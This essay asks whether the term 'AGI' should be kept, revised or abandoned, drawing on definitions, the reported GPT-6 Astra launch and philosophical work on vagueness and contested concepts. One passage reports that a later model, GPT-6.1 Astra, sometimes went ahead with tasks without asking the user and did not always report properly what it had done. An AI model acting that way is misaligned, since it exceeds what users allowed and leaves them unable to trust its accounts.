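# Should "AGI" be kept, revised or abandoned? Vague concepts and conceptual engineering

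## What people mean by AGI, and the three options

People broadly agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine whose mental abilities range as widely as a person's, but they agree on little else. Some mean a system that can do most paid work, some mean one that picks up new skills as fast as a human does, and some mean one that beats humans at everything. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, told reporters he believed his company had achieved AGI. The organisation whose test OpenAI's new model had just topped would not make that claim. Both were looking at the same model and mostly the same results, so they disagreed at least partly about the term. People could keep using the term loosely, give it a stricter meaning, or stop using it, and each option has its defenders.

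### Where the term came from

The older term, "artificial intelligence", comes from John McCarthy's proposal for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and he and his colleagues were aiming at the whole of human intelligence. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still withhold the name AGI from OpenAI's model, recounts that by about 2000 people were using the term for chess programs, spam filters and talking guides in shopping centres. In 2001 a group of researchers around Ben Goertzel, tired of this, set out to write a book about the original aim but could not find a title. They rejected "Real AI", and nobody liked "Synthetic Intelligence". Shane Legg, who had just finished his master's degree and later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence" on the group's mailing list, partly because the abbreviation was easy to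 say. The group chose it in 2002, and a series of workshops used the name from 2006.

They were not the first to use the phrase. Mark Gubrud, a physicist, had used it in a 1997 article on automated arms production and the dangers of new technology. Hardly anyone noticed until around 2005, when he mentioned it in one of the community's online discussions.

The new name was meant to mark a contrast with "narrow" AI, programs that do one thing, however well. The standard example was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that researchers took up the term to get the field back to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard it as a put-down of everyone else's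 work. Goertzel, on the other side, recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that people who talked of building thinking machines were seen as cranks. A term used this way needs no criterion for when the goal has been reached, as long as the people using it know roughly what direction to work in.

The meaning of AGI has since shifted. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, expected a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later test, often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a robot to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Machines kept failing at physical tasks like these while they improved at mathematics and text, and Mitchell notes that the common definitions then quietly dropped physical abilities. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an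 internet connection.

### Six definitions

OpenAI's and Nvidia's definitions below come from Fox Business's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. François Chollet's is the working definition that ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs his puzzle tests for AI, gives in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Whose definition | What AGI is | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in its charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | The share of paid work that a system does better than people |
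| Google DeepMind researchers, in a 2023 preprint | A system with a wide range of non-physical skills, graded from "Emerging" up to "Superhuman" | Breadth and quality of performance, scored separately |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | A system with all the cognitive abilities that people have | The absence of gaps |
| François Chollet and ARC Prize | A system able to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can" | How quickly a system learns, whatever it already knows |
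| Ben Goertzel | A system that solves varied problems in varied settings, including kinds its makers did not foresee | Versatility; the human level has no special standing |
| Nvidia, the chip maker | A system that passes professional examinations across many fields with top-tier scores | Examination results |

These definitions are all less precise than the table makes them look. OpenAI's wording leaves open whether to count jobs, hours or wages, and whether "humans" means average workers or good ones. The company has also described AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, a wording that doesn't mention work and that The Next Web quoted in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). The DeepMind researchers of 2023 did not specify which tasks to use, how many of them a system must perform to count as general rather than narrow, or how to set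 the human level for comparison. Their lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, told Scientific American that the choice of tasks was still a matter for research.

DeepMind went further in March 2026 with a framework that Legg co-wrote. As Huxiu describes it, the framework splits cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compares a system with ordinary people on each. Current models are very uneven, or "jagged". They are ahead of most people in mathematics and factual recall, but behind them in learning from new experience and reading social situations. Someone who holds Hassabis's definition will conclude from the weak faculties that current models are not AGI. Under OpenAI's definition, those weaknesses matter only to the extent that they limit the work a system can do.

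Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats level of ability and generality as separate dimensions. He told Musser that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. If the G in AGI is what matters, he argues, AGI arrived when machines acquired language. He and Peter Norvig made this argument in 2023. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, agrees that generality is what matters but concludes that AGI has not arrived, because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to learn from the entire internet first.

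### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model can operate ordinary software much as an office worker does, filling in forms or laying out a circuit board. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

His claim was softer than the slogan. He said that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and he left users to decide for themselves. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", a remark that Siegler picked up in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Fortune (2026) reported that he told reporters it had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted. In an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he guessed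 that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That is a prediction about what people will be willing to call AGI, not a measurement of the model. Asked at the briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied, in Huxiu's account, that the word no longer affected the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission-level, even spiritual, idea.

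His colleagues had given other answers. About a week earlier, Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but that before the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there. That figure makes sense only if the end point is fixed. The Next Web (2026) noted that OpenAI's official account left the term out of its launch posts and listed benchmark scores.

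On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, congratulated OpenAI on X and wrote, without hedging, "AGI has arrived." Nvidia had made the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. Huang had said nearly the same thing in March, as reported in Kahn's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026), so it is unclear what had changed by September. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester agreed that AGI had arrived, but complained that Huang had never defined the term and accused Marcus of raising the bar towards superintelligence.

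ARC Prize had more evidence than anyone else outside OpenAI, since it had tested Astra itself. Its benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small abstract games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve all of them. Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

The gap comes from the software around the model, which testers call a harness. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote as it played. The Provider Adapter harness let it use features OpenAI had designed for it, which kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long histories so that earlier work stayed usable. With these features, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra's score therefore depends on whether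 "Astra" means the model or the model plus its memory system. ARC Prize publishes both scores, treats the Standard one as the fair comparison between companies, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under Standard conditions.

Even after the higher score, ARC Prize wrote, "We are not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It reasoned that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the world outside them does not. But in a statement for OpenAI's launch, which Live Science quotes in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model the organisation had ever tested.

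A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which belongs to the research community that made the term popular, examined the claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold. It then checked Astra against tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, from Alan Turing's imitation game to the coffee test and a list of ten tasks by Marcus and Miles Brundage, of which a system should pass eight. The society concluded that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists, and that Astra had not been directly evaluated on some of the proposed dimensions. It also pointed out that it is easy to credit one model with what a company's systems can do between them. OpenAI had just announced a proposed proof of a famous problem about fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had produced it and Astra had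 only helped to formalise and verify it.

The argument soon moved to superintelligence. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had written with Claude. Inc. Russia reported that an outside specialist's technical checks had succeeded by 27 November, though the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, had not yet recognised a solution. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, but named no model, as El Cronista points out in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that there was still no car able to drive itself everywhere, a skill that most 17-year-olds pick up in 20 hours, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*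 (2026). Minsky's standard, a machine that could grease a car, also required physical skill. Legg, who proposed the name AGI, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, still treating it as a future event nearly three months after Brockman had welcomed everyone to the AGI era.

### Word, concept, definition

These disputes are easier to follow if we distinguish words, concepts and definitions. A word is a sign, such as the letters "AGI". A concept is the way a person using the word sorts things into those it applies to and those it doesn't. A definition is a sentence that tries to specify the concept. "Water" and "eau" are two words for one concept, and people had that concept for thousands of years before any chemist could define water as H2O.

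With AGI, using one word for several concepts is a more common problem than using several words for one concept. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious. Changing the word can also leave the concept unchanged. Some of the scientists at Dartmouth wanted to call their field "complex information processing", and they would presumably have built the same programs under that name. But Scientific American suggested that people might be slower to think of the machine as a person if AGI had a name like that.

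So a definition of the kind Marcus demanded from Huang would settle less than it seems to. If Huang had added Nvidia's own standard to his post, readers could have checked his claim against examination scores. Marcus would very probably still have objected, because he doubts that general intelligence consists in passing examinations. The definition would have told everyone what Huang meant by AGI, but not what the rest of us should mean by it. Lacking a definition doesn't by itself make a concept defective either, since few people could define "chair" but they have no trouble using the word. Whether AGI's problem is vagueness, ambiguity or a deeper dispute over values is a separate question, and the remedy depends on the answer.

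### Keep, revise or eliminate

Philosophers use the term "conceptual engineering" for assessing how well a concept serves its purpose and then keeping, changing, replacing or dropping it. For "AGI", the three options are to keep it, revise it or abandon it, and the choice can differ between uses, such as a conference title and a contract.

To keep AGI is to leave it as an umbrella term, a broad word for a whole area, while narrower terms do the exact work. "Vegetable" lives this way. Botanists have no such category, and cooks apply the word to roots, leaves, fruits and even mushrooms, which are not plants. No one minds, because a recipe asks for carrots. The arrangement creaks when somebody hangs money on the broad word. In 1893 the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether a tomato was a vegetable, because the tariff taxed vegetables and let fruit in free. (It was, the court held,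 since people serve it with dinner and not as dessert.)

To revise AGI is to keep the word and give it a stricter meaning that serves a stated purpose. "Organic" on food labels was revised in this way. Growers and shops had used it for years for anything that seemed natural enough, until the US Department of Agriculture introduced national rules in 2002 on which fertilisers and pesticides farmers may use, with certification for most sellers. Shoppers gained a label they could check, but some careful farmers without a certificate could no longer use a word they had been using honestly. DeepMind's levels and Chollet's learning efficiency are both proposals of this sort, but nobody in the field has the department's power to enforce one of them.

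Eliminating the term "AGI" means no longer using it, in science or everywhere, and speaking directly of the things it lumps together. Doctors once diagnosed dropsy, a swelling of the body with fluid. After learning that heart failure, kidney disease and liver damage can each cause the swelling and need different treatments, they began diagnosing those conditions instead. The psychologist Alison Gopnik gives a reason for treating AGI the same way when she says that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", only different abilities that sometimes interfere with each other.

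Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has abandoned the term "AGI" because he thinks it sounds too much like science fiction, and he writes of "powerful AI" instead. He may not have abandoned the concept, though. He describes powerful AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre, and people can argue about whether that has arrived much as they argue about AGI.

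## Vague, ambiguous or contested: what is wrong with the term

The term "AGI" is vague, ambiguous and contested. When Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", he was treating the term as vague, with no sharp boundary and with Astra as a borderline case on which sensible people can disagree. He was right that it is vague, but that is the mildest of the three faults. The term is also ambiguous because people use it with several distinct meanings, and contested because their arguments over which meaning is right are partly about what matters in a machine. Drawing a sharper boundary reduces the vagueness but not the ambiguity. Saying which meaning you intend removes the ambiguity, but it won't persuade someone who thinks you picked the wrong one.

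### The heap

A word is vague when it has borderline cases that no further information would settle. A man 1.8 metres in height is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him again won't help. The Greek philosopher Eubulides, in the fourth century BC, usually gets the credit for turning this into a paradox. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) it runs like this:

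1. One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
2. If one grain does not make a heap, then two grains don't.
3. If two grains don't, then three don't.
4. And so on, up to: if 999,999 grains don't make a heap, then a million don't.
5. Therefore a million grains do not make a heap.

Each premise looks true, because a single grain can't make the difference, and the reasoning is of the simplest kind. Yet the conclusion is plainly false, and the same argument run backwards from a million grains would imply that one grain is a heap.

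Such an argument about another word needs a scale that decides whether the word applies, very small steps along it, and a clear case at each end. OpenAI's charter definition requires "highly autonomous" systems, and autonomy can be measured by how long a system can work before a person has to step in. A system that needs help every minute is not highly autonomous, and one more second without help can't make it so. Repeating that step leads to the conclusion that even a system that has worked alone for ten years is not highly autonomous.

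Most philosophers think the argument contains a mistake, but they disagree about where. To see what their answers imply, suppose that everyone accepts OpenAI's definition and that Astra is a borderline case of it.

Epistemicists think that one of the "if" steps is false, so some particular grain does turn a non-heap into a heap, though we can never find out which one. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, thinks the position of the line depends on how all speakers of a language are disposed to use the word, in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. If he is right, "GPT-6 Astra is AGI" is already true or already false. Either Huang or Marcus is right, but only by luck, because a system almost indistinguishable from Astra could lie on the other side of the line. This view preserves ordinary logic, but it requires believing in exact boundaries that nobody could discover.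 That is especially hard to accept for a phrase like "highly autonomous", which people have applied to software for only a short time and not very consistently.

Supervaluationists deny that there is a hidden line. They say we could reasonably draw the line in many places, and that a statement is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing it. If a day alone and a month alone are both acceptable thresholds, and Astra could manage a week, then "Astra is AGI" is neither true nor false. "Astra is AGI or it isn't" is still true, because it holds wherever we draw the line. So is "some model was the first AGI", although there may be no particular model we could truly call the first. Critics find that hard to accept. They also ask which lines count as acceptable, since that boundary seems just as vague as the original one.

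Degree theorists say that truth comes in degrees, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. Each "if" step in the heap argument is then very nearly true, and the tiny shortfalls add up over a million steps. "Astra is AGI" might be true to degree 0.7. When Mark Chen said OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI, he more likely meant a distance than a degree of truth. A climber who is 80% of the way up a mountain isn't on the summit to degree 0.8. The main difficulty is explaining where the numbers come from, which is harder than usual for AGI because we can't always rank two systems. Two reddish patches may differ in hue, brightness and saturation, so that there is no answer to which is redder. Likewise, one model may be better at mathematics and another at remembering what it did last week.

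So on any of these views, a flat claim that "AGI has arrived" is unwarranted for a borderline system, because the speaker can't know it, or it isn't true, or it is only partly true. But people get by well with vague words, and when they need a boundary they stipulate one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses the example of "child". Nobody can make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, but we let people use it that way for a purpose, and we judge their boundary by whether it is simple, useful and close to ordinary usage.

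Stipulating a meaning goes wrong when the speaker doesn't admit to doing it. For example, it is unclear whether cutting one head off a two-headed man counts as decapitating him. If a speaker announced that "decapitate" means "remove a head", listeners might mistake this stipulation for a discovery about decapitation. Readers who don't know Nvidia's standard could easily misunderstand Huang's post in the same way.

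Doubt about whether a word applies sometimes comes from missing facts rather than from a flaw in the word. You can find where a snake's tail begins, for example, by following the ribs until they stop. Some of the doubt about whether Astra is AGI is similar. The AGI Society noted that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the tests that researchers have proposed. Running those tests would remove part of the uncertainty without any theory of vagueness.

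### One word, several quantities

"Child" is also ambiguous. It can mean a young person or somebody's offspring, and a woman of sixty is a child only in the second sense. Ambiguity differs from vagueness in practice because a speaker can resolve it by saying which sense she meant, without giving the word a new meaning. By this test "AGI" is ambiguous. Brockman can say that he means the charter definition and Chollet can say that he means efficiency in learning, and both are using the term in a sense it already has. Each of these senses is also vague in its own way.

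In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones (2026) compares three of the most cited attempts to define AGI: DeepMind's levels, Chollet's learning efficiency, and a 33-author proposal that scores a system against a well-educated adult, using a theory of mental abilities from psychology. Aguilera Briones concludes that they define three different quantities rather than giving three estimates of the same one.

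The published scores support him. A columnist for the news site Infobae compared several of them. In GDPval, an OpenAI test, judges compare a model's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations without knowing which is which. GPT-4o won or tied 12.4% of the time, and GPT-5.2 Thinking, in December 2025, 70.9%. On the 33 authors' scale, where 100% means matching the educated adult, GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories. If everyone agreed that AGI begins at exactly 70% on GDPval, one meaning of the word would no longer be vague. But we would learn nothing about memory from that agreement, and Chollet would have no reason to change his mind.

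Even OpenAI's definition contains two quantities, the value of the work and the autonomy of the worker. GDPval covers the first, using complete, well-specified assignments. For the second, the columnist turns to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and measures the difficulty of a task by the time a skilled person would need for it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks of about 12 hours, but eight times in ten only on tasks of 70 minutes. These results will impress someone who cares about what a system can sometimes do far more than someone who wants it to work unsupervised.

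Aguilera Briones also tested a typical claim that AGI has arrived against each family of definitions. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held up only under definitions based on performance. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the psychological battery and Chollet's approach, and it could not be settled under the economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers. He did the scoring alone, with evidence from 2024 and 2025, so a newer model might change some of the results. But his point requires only that two definitions give different results for the same system.

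The definitions of AGI differ too much for a supervaluationist to treat them as acceptable ways of drawing a single line, so that a system is AGI only when it meets all of them. The philosopher David Lewis did treat vagueness as a kind of extreme ambiguity, but one in which many precise concepts lie very close together. The definitions of AGI are more like the two meanings of "bank". When someone says that she walked to the bank, we ask which kind she meant instead of looking for a claim that is true of both.

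### Gallie's contested concepts

Unlike with an ambiguous word such as "bank", people argue over what "AGI" really means even after each side has explained itself. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described words that cause this kind of dispute in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). In his example, two people who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or in tempera still agree on what those words mean, but if they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they probably don't agree on what "work of art" means. Gallie thought that words such as "art", "democracy" and "social justice" cause endless disputes among people who use them competently, and that the disputes are reasonable.

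Gallie imagined a sports championship in which each team plays in its own style and no points decide the winner. Supporters try to convince one another that their team plays the game best. Bowker and Atkinson (2026), writing about medical education in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, call this a championship without a scoreboard and think the contest keeps the game worth playing. Gallie set seven conditions for an essentially contested concept, and AGI meets most of them.

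| Gallie's condition | Does AGI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Applying the word credits something with an achievement | Mostly. Companies announce AGI with pride, and people who fear it do so because they expect it to be so capable |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes: breadth, learning, autonomy, memory and more |
| People can describe it differently by giving the parts different weight | Yes. Hassabis looks for gaps, OpenAI for paid work |
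| The concept can change as circumstances change | Yes. Physical skills dropped out of the common definitions |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use, and defends its own | Mostly. Brockman left the verdict to users, but Huang's post mentioned no rival view |
| All sides derive their use from an original exemplar whose authority they accept | Doubtful |
| Continued competition plausibly sustains or improves on what the exemplar achieved | Partly |

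For Gallie, an exemplar is something like the first team that everyone agrees played the game superbly, which later teams all claim to follow. The obvious candidate for AGI is the human mind. Nearly all the definitions refer to it, but they emphasize different abilities, such as earning a wage, passing examinations or learning a new game in minutes. Gallie expects rivals to read the exemplar differently, so this alone isn't a problem. But Goertzel gives the human level no special standing, so not everyone accepts its authority. A human being also isn't an example of *artificial* general intelligence. No machine serves as the exemplar either, because people dispute whether any machine has qualified as AGI.

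How much this matters depends on how one reads Gallie. Many interpreters play down the exemplar condition. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, thinks it is the key to the whole theory, and compares contested words with "water" and "tiger", whose meaning depends on actual samples as well as on descriptions in people's heads. If Evnine is right, the rival uses of "democracy" are uses of one concept because they share an exemplar. Without an exemplar, people who argue about AGI may be using one word for several concepts, which would make the term ambiguous. Aguilera Briones leaves the question open and makes only the weaker claim, which seems safe, that more evidence about what machines can do won't by itself end the disagreement, since AGI meets several of the other conditions.

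The last condition also has some support. Chollet's refusal to accept test scores as proof of intelligence gave the field a new kind of test, and companies then had to improve their models to do well on it. But such a dispute works best when the parties care more about the subject than about winning, and some of the parties to this one are raising money.

### A word that describes and praises

Much depends on Gallie's first condition, and there is an argument that AGI meets it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart 2024) claims that "intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that describes and evaluates at once. "Cruel" is a standard example, since calling an act cruel both describes and condemns it, and the two are hard to separate. Calling behaviour intelligent likewise describes it and counts it as good. Anyone who defines or measures such a concept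 has to decide which behaviours to include, and therefore which ones to value. AGI inherits this feature from intelligence and adds a further question about which machines are worth building.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace these choices through the definitions. OpenAI's wording puts paid work above unpaid work. The DeepMind researchers of 2023 left out physical tasks without explaining why, although testing whether a robot can make coffee is no harder than testing many mental skills. They said they wanted only a common language for comparing models, but they rejected purely economic definitions because people value other things as well. That reason is defensible, but it is a value judgment. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not regard any of this as a mistake, but they object to people presenting such choices as purely technical, and they want the people AI affects to have a say in them.

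Even if values shape how people define AGI, whether a system is AGI need not be a matter of opinion. Doctors' values affect where they draw the line for high blood pressure, but whether a patient is over the line is a fact. Similarly, once someone has chosen Chollet's definition, how efficiently Astra learns is something to measure. Values become relevant again when somebody else asks why we should measure that.

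### Forbidding the word

David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* offers a way to check how much of the September quarrel was about facts and how much was about the word. It calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some term means. In his best-known example, which comes from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. People who agree about where the man and the squirrel were can still disagree about whether he went round it. He did if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, and he didn't if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

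Chalmers's test, the method of elimination, has three steps:

1. Forbid the disputed term, along with its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still really disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, it is part of the dispute if settling it either way would bring reasonable parties to agree on the original question.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about that sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was almost certainly verbal.

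Some terms are so basic that nobody can state a disagreement about them without using them, and "good" may be one. "AGI" is not that basic, because we have plenty of other words for working, learning and remembering.

If we forbid the terms "AGI" and "human-level intelligence", several factual questions from September 2026 remain. ARC Prize held back partly because its games have fixed rules and definite goals. Would Astra do as well in a job where nobody had fixed either? How long can it work before it makes a mistake that a competent employee wouldn't? Does it get better at a job by doing it for a month? Infobae's columnist thinks that current systems still fall short on the last two. He points to GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI halted on 28 September. According to Saachi Jain, who is responsible for the company's safety systems, the model sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking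 the user and didn't always report properly what it had done. This evidence concerns a later model than the one Brockman was introducing, but it bears on whether anyone should call such systems "highly autonomous".

Disagreements about values would also remain if the term were banned. People could agree on every answer to those questions and still disagree about how many blunders to tolerate in an otherwise brilliant system, or whether unpaid care of a sick parent belongs among the tasks that count. Joscha Bach objects that models had to learn from the entire internet. Someone who cares only about what models can do after training need not object, and no experiment would show that either of them was wrong.

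The rest of the dispute is verbal. Whether Astra solved the games depends on whether "Astra" includes OpenAI's memory features, and since ARC Prize publishes scores with and without them, the only remaining question is which score to quote. In such cases, Chalmers splits the term with subscripts. We could distinguish AGI-by-examination from AGI-by-learning, and then ask whether Huang and Marcus disagree about either. They might well agree that Astra passes hard examinations, which would leave the question of whether passing them shows much.

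Chalmers points out that whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is arguing. The dispute between Brockman and ARC Prize seems to have a factual core, which is how well Astra copes outside the games. If ARC Prize learned that Astra did just as well in the open world, it would probably move closer to Brockman's verdict. But if Brockman learned that Astra did much worse there, he might not take back his welcome, because he had treated AGI as something fuzzy that arrives gradually. To the extent that he wouldn't, Chalmers's condition implies that the two sides were using the word differently.

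### Bargaining over a word

Chalmers thinks the verbal part of a dispute is sometimes worth arguing about. Even if all parties agree on exactly what happened, whether a killing counts as "murder" matters to the accused, and whether a government's conduct counts as "torture" affects people's attitudes towards it.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013) give a more general account in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*. They describe two cooks who taste the same chilli and disagree about whether it is spicy. Neither doubts what the other tasted, and no independent fact fixes how hot a dish must be to count as spicy. The cooks argue because the label affects what happens next, since nobody adds more pepper once everybody calls the chilli spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which speakers press for a way of using a word by using it that way.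 They find the same thing in an argument over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete, between people who knew all about his speed, strength and race wins.

"Welcome to the AGI era" fits the description well. Brockman told the reporters little about Astra that they couldn't already learn from OpenAI's benchmark scores. He added a proposal to use "AGI" in a way that covers this model, and ARC Prize declined. The label has consequences here as well, since reaching the goal it was founded to reach changes a company's standing with investors, rivals and governments. Marcus's complaint about Huang's post therefore misses part of what was going on. Evidence would support a claim about his company's customers and their models, but to support a way of using a word, Huang would have had to explain why the rest of us should adopt it.

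Sometimes people bargain openly over which word to use. On 29 September Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the next day Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, told his state's agencies to keep the old term. According to Infobae, the federal order for now gives the new word the same legal definition as the old one. The two men could therefore disagree about which word officials should use without disagreeing about any machine.

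Teresa Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that bargaining over how to use a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two people can agree on how to use "AGI" and still disagree about whether anyone should build it, and two engineers can argue over a label for a database column without deeply differing in their values. Not everyone who argues about AGI is bargaining over the word, either. When Legg raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028, he must have had a meaning in mind and been estimating whether machines would meet it. A colleague who used the word as he does and put the chance at 10% would be disagreeing with him about machines rather than about the word.

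## Cluster concepts, and whether the features of AGI go together

People who think that each rival definition is partly right can treat AGI as what philosophers call a cluster concept. A system then counts as AGI if it has enough of the features that the definitions mention, such as wide knowledge, quick learning, memory and the ability to work alone, but no single feature is required. Using a cluster concept takes a list of features, a weight for each and a threshold, and people can disagree about all of these. The disagreements matter little when the features usually occur together, because nearly everything then has most of them or hardly any, and any sensible weights give the same result. When the features often occur separately, whether a system counts as AGI depends on the weights.

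### Games and tigers

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Chess can be won or lost, but nobody wins when a child plays at throwing a ball against a wall and catching it. Patience has no opponent, and a professional footballer may not enjoy playing. Wittgenstein found only overlapping similarities, like those in build, eyes and walk among members of a family, yet people use the word "game" without difficulty.

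Later philosophers made the idea exact enough to calculate with. Give each feature a weight w, and let x be 1 if a thing has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, or a number in between if the feature comes in degrees. The concept applies when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t,

where t is the threshold. No single feature is necessary as long as the others can reach t without it.

Suppose that rules, skill, competition, amusement and the possibility of winning are worth one point each, and that an activity needs three points to count as a game. Chess gets five points and patience four. Ring-a-ring-o'-roses, another of Wittgenstein's examples, gets only two, for rules and amusement, so it doesn't count as a game. Waltzing has rules, skill and amusement, so it does. Changing the weights can't fix this, because waltzing has every feature on the list that ring-a-ring-o'-roses has, and one more. Someone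 would have to find a missing feature to add to the list.

Nothing makes the features of games occur together, and knowing that an activity has rules tells you little about whether anyone can win it. The philosopher of science Richard Boyd was interested in clusters that do support predictions. Brett Reynolds's *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) sums up Boyd's idea of a homeostatic property cluster: the properties tend to occur together, causal mechanisms keep them together, and the boundary can be fuzzy. The name comes from homeostasis, the way a body keeps conditions such as its temperature steady. Biological species are the standard example. If you see a tiger's stripes, you can safely predict a tiger's teeth, because tigers inherit both. If AGI were a cluster of this kind, finding some of its abilities in a machine would be a reason to expect the others, including untested ones.

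### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to write the list down. The 33-author paper takes a well-educated adult as its standard and draws its abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and using statistics to find which results rise and fall together. Gary Marcus, a co-author, already had this definition when he complained that Huang had none.

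The theory puts general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones below those. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started from a list of 16 broad abilities and left out six physical or sensory ones. Smell and touch are among those missing. They ended up with ten:

- general knowledge
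- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory, for holding information in mind
- long-term memory storage, for learning new things and keeping them
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each ability is worth 10 points, divided among narrower skills. In reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points and planning one. An evaluator might test storage by asking a model about the main conflict in a film it watched last weekend, or working memory by asking it to repeat a sentence in a deeper voice. Because there is no fixed set of questions and anyone can grade with the best tests available, two graders may give the same model different scores.

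GPT-5's score of 57% consists of full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, nearly full marks for knowledge, 7 points for reasoning, 6 for hearing, 3 or 4 each for working memory, retrieval, vision and speed, and nothing for storage. Every ability improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5 except storage, retrieval and speed, which stayed the same, so GPT-5's profile was still very jagged. An earlier version of the paper put GPT-5 at 58%, the figure that *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) quotes. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, not Astra or any of its immediate predecessors.

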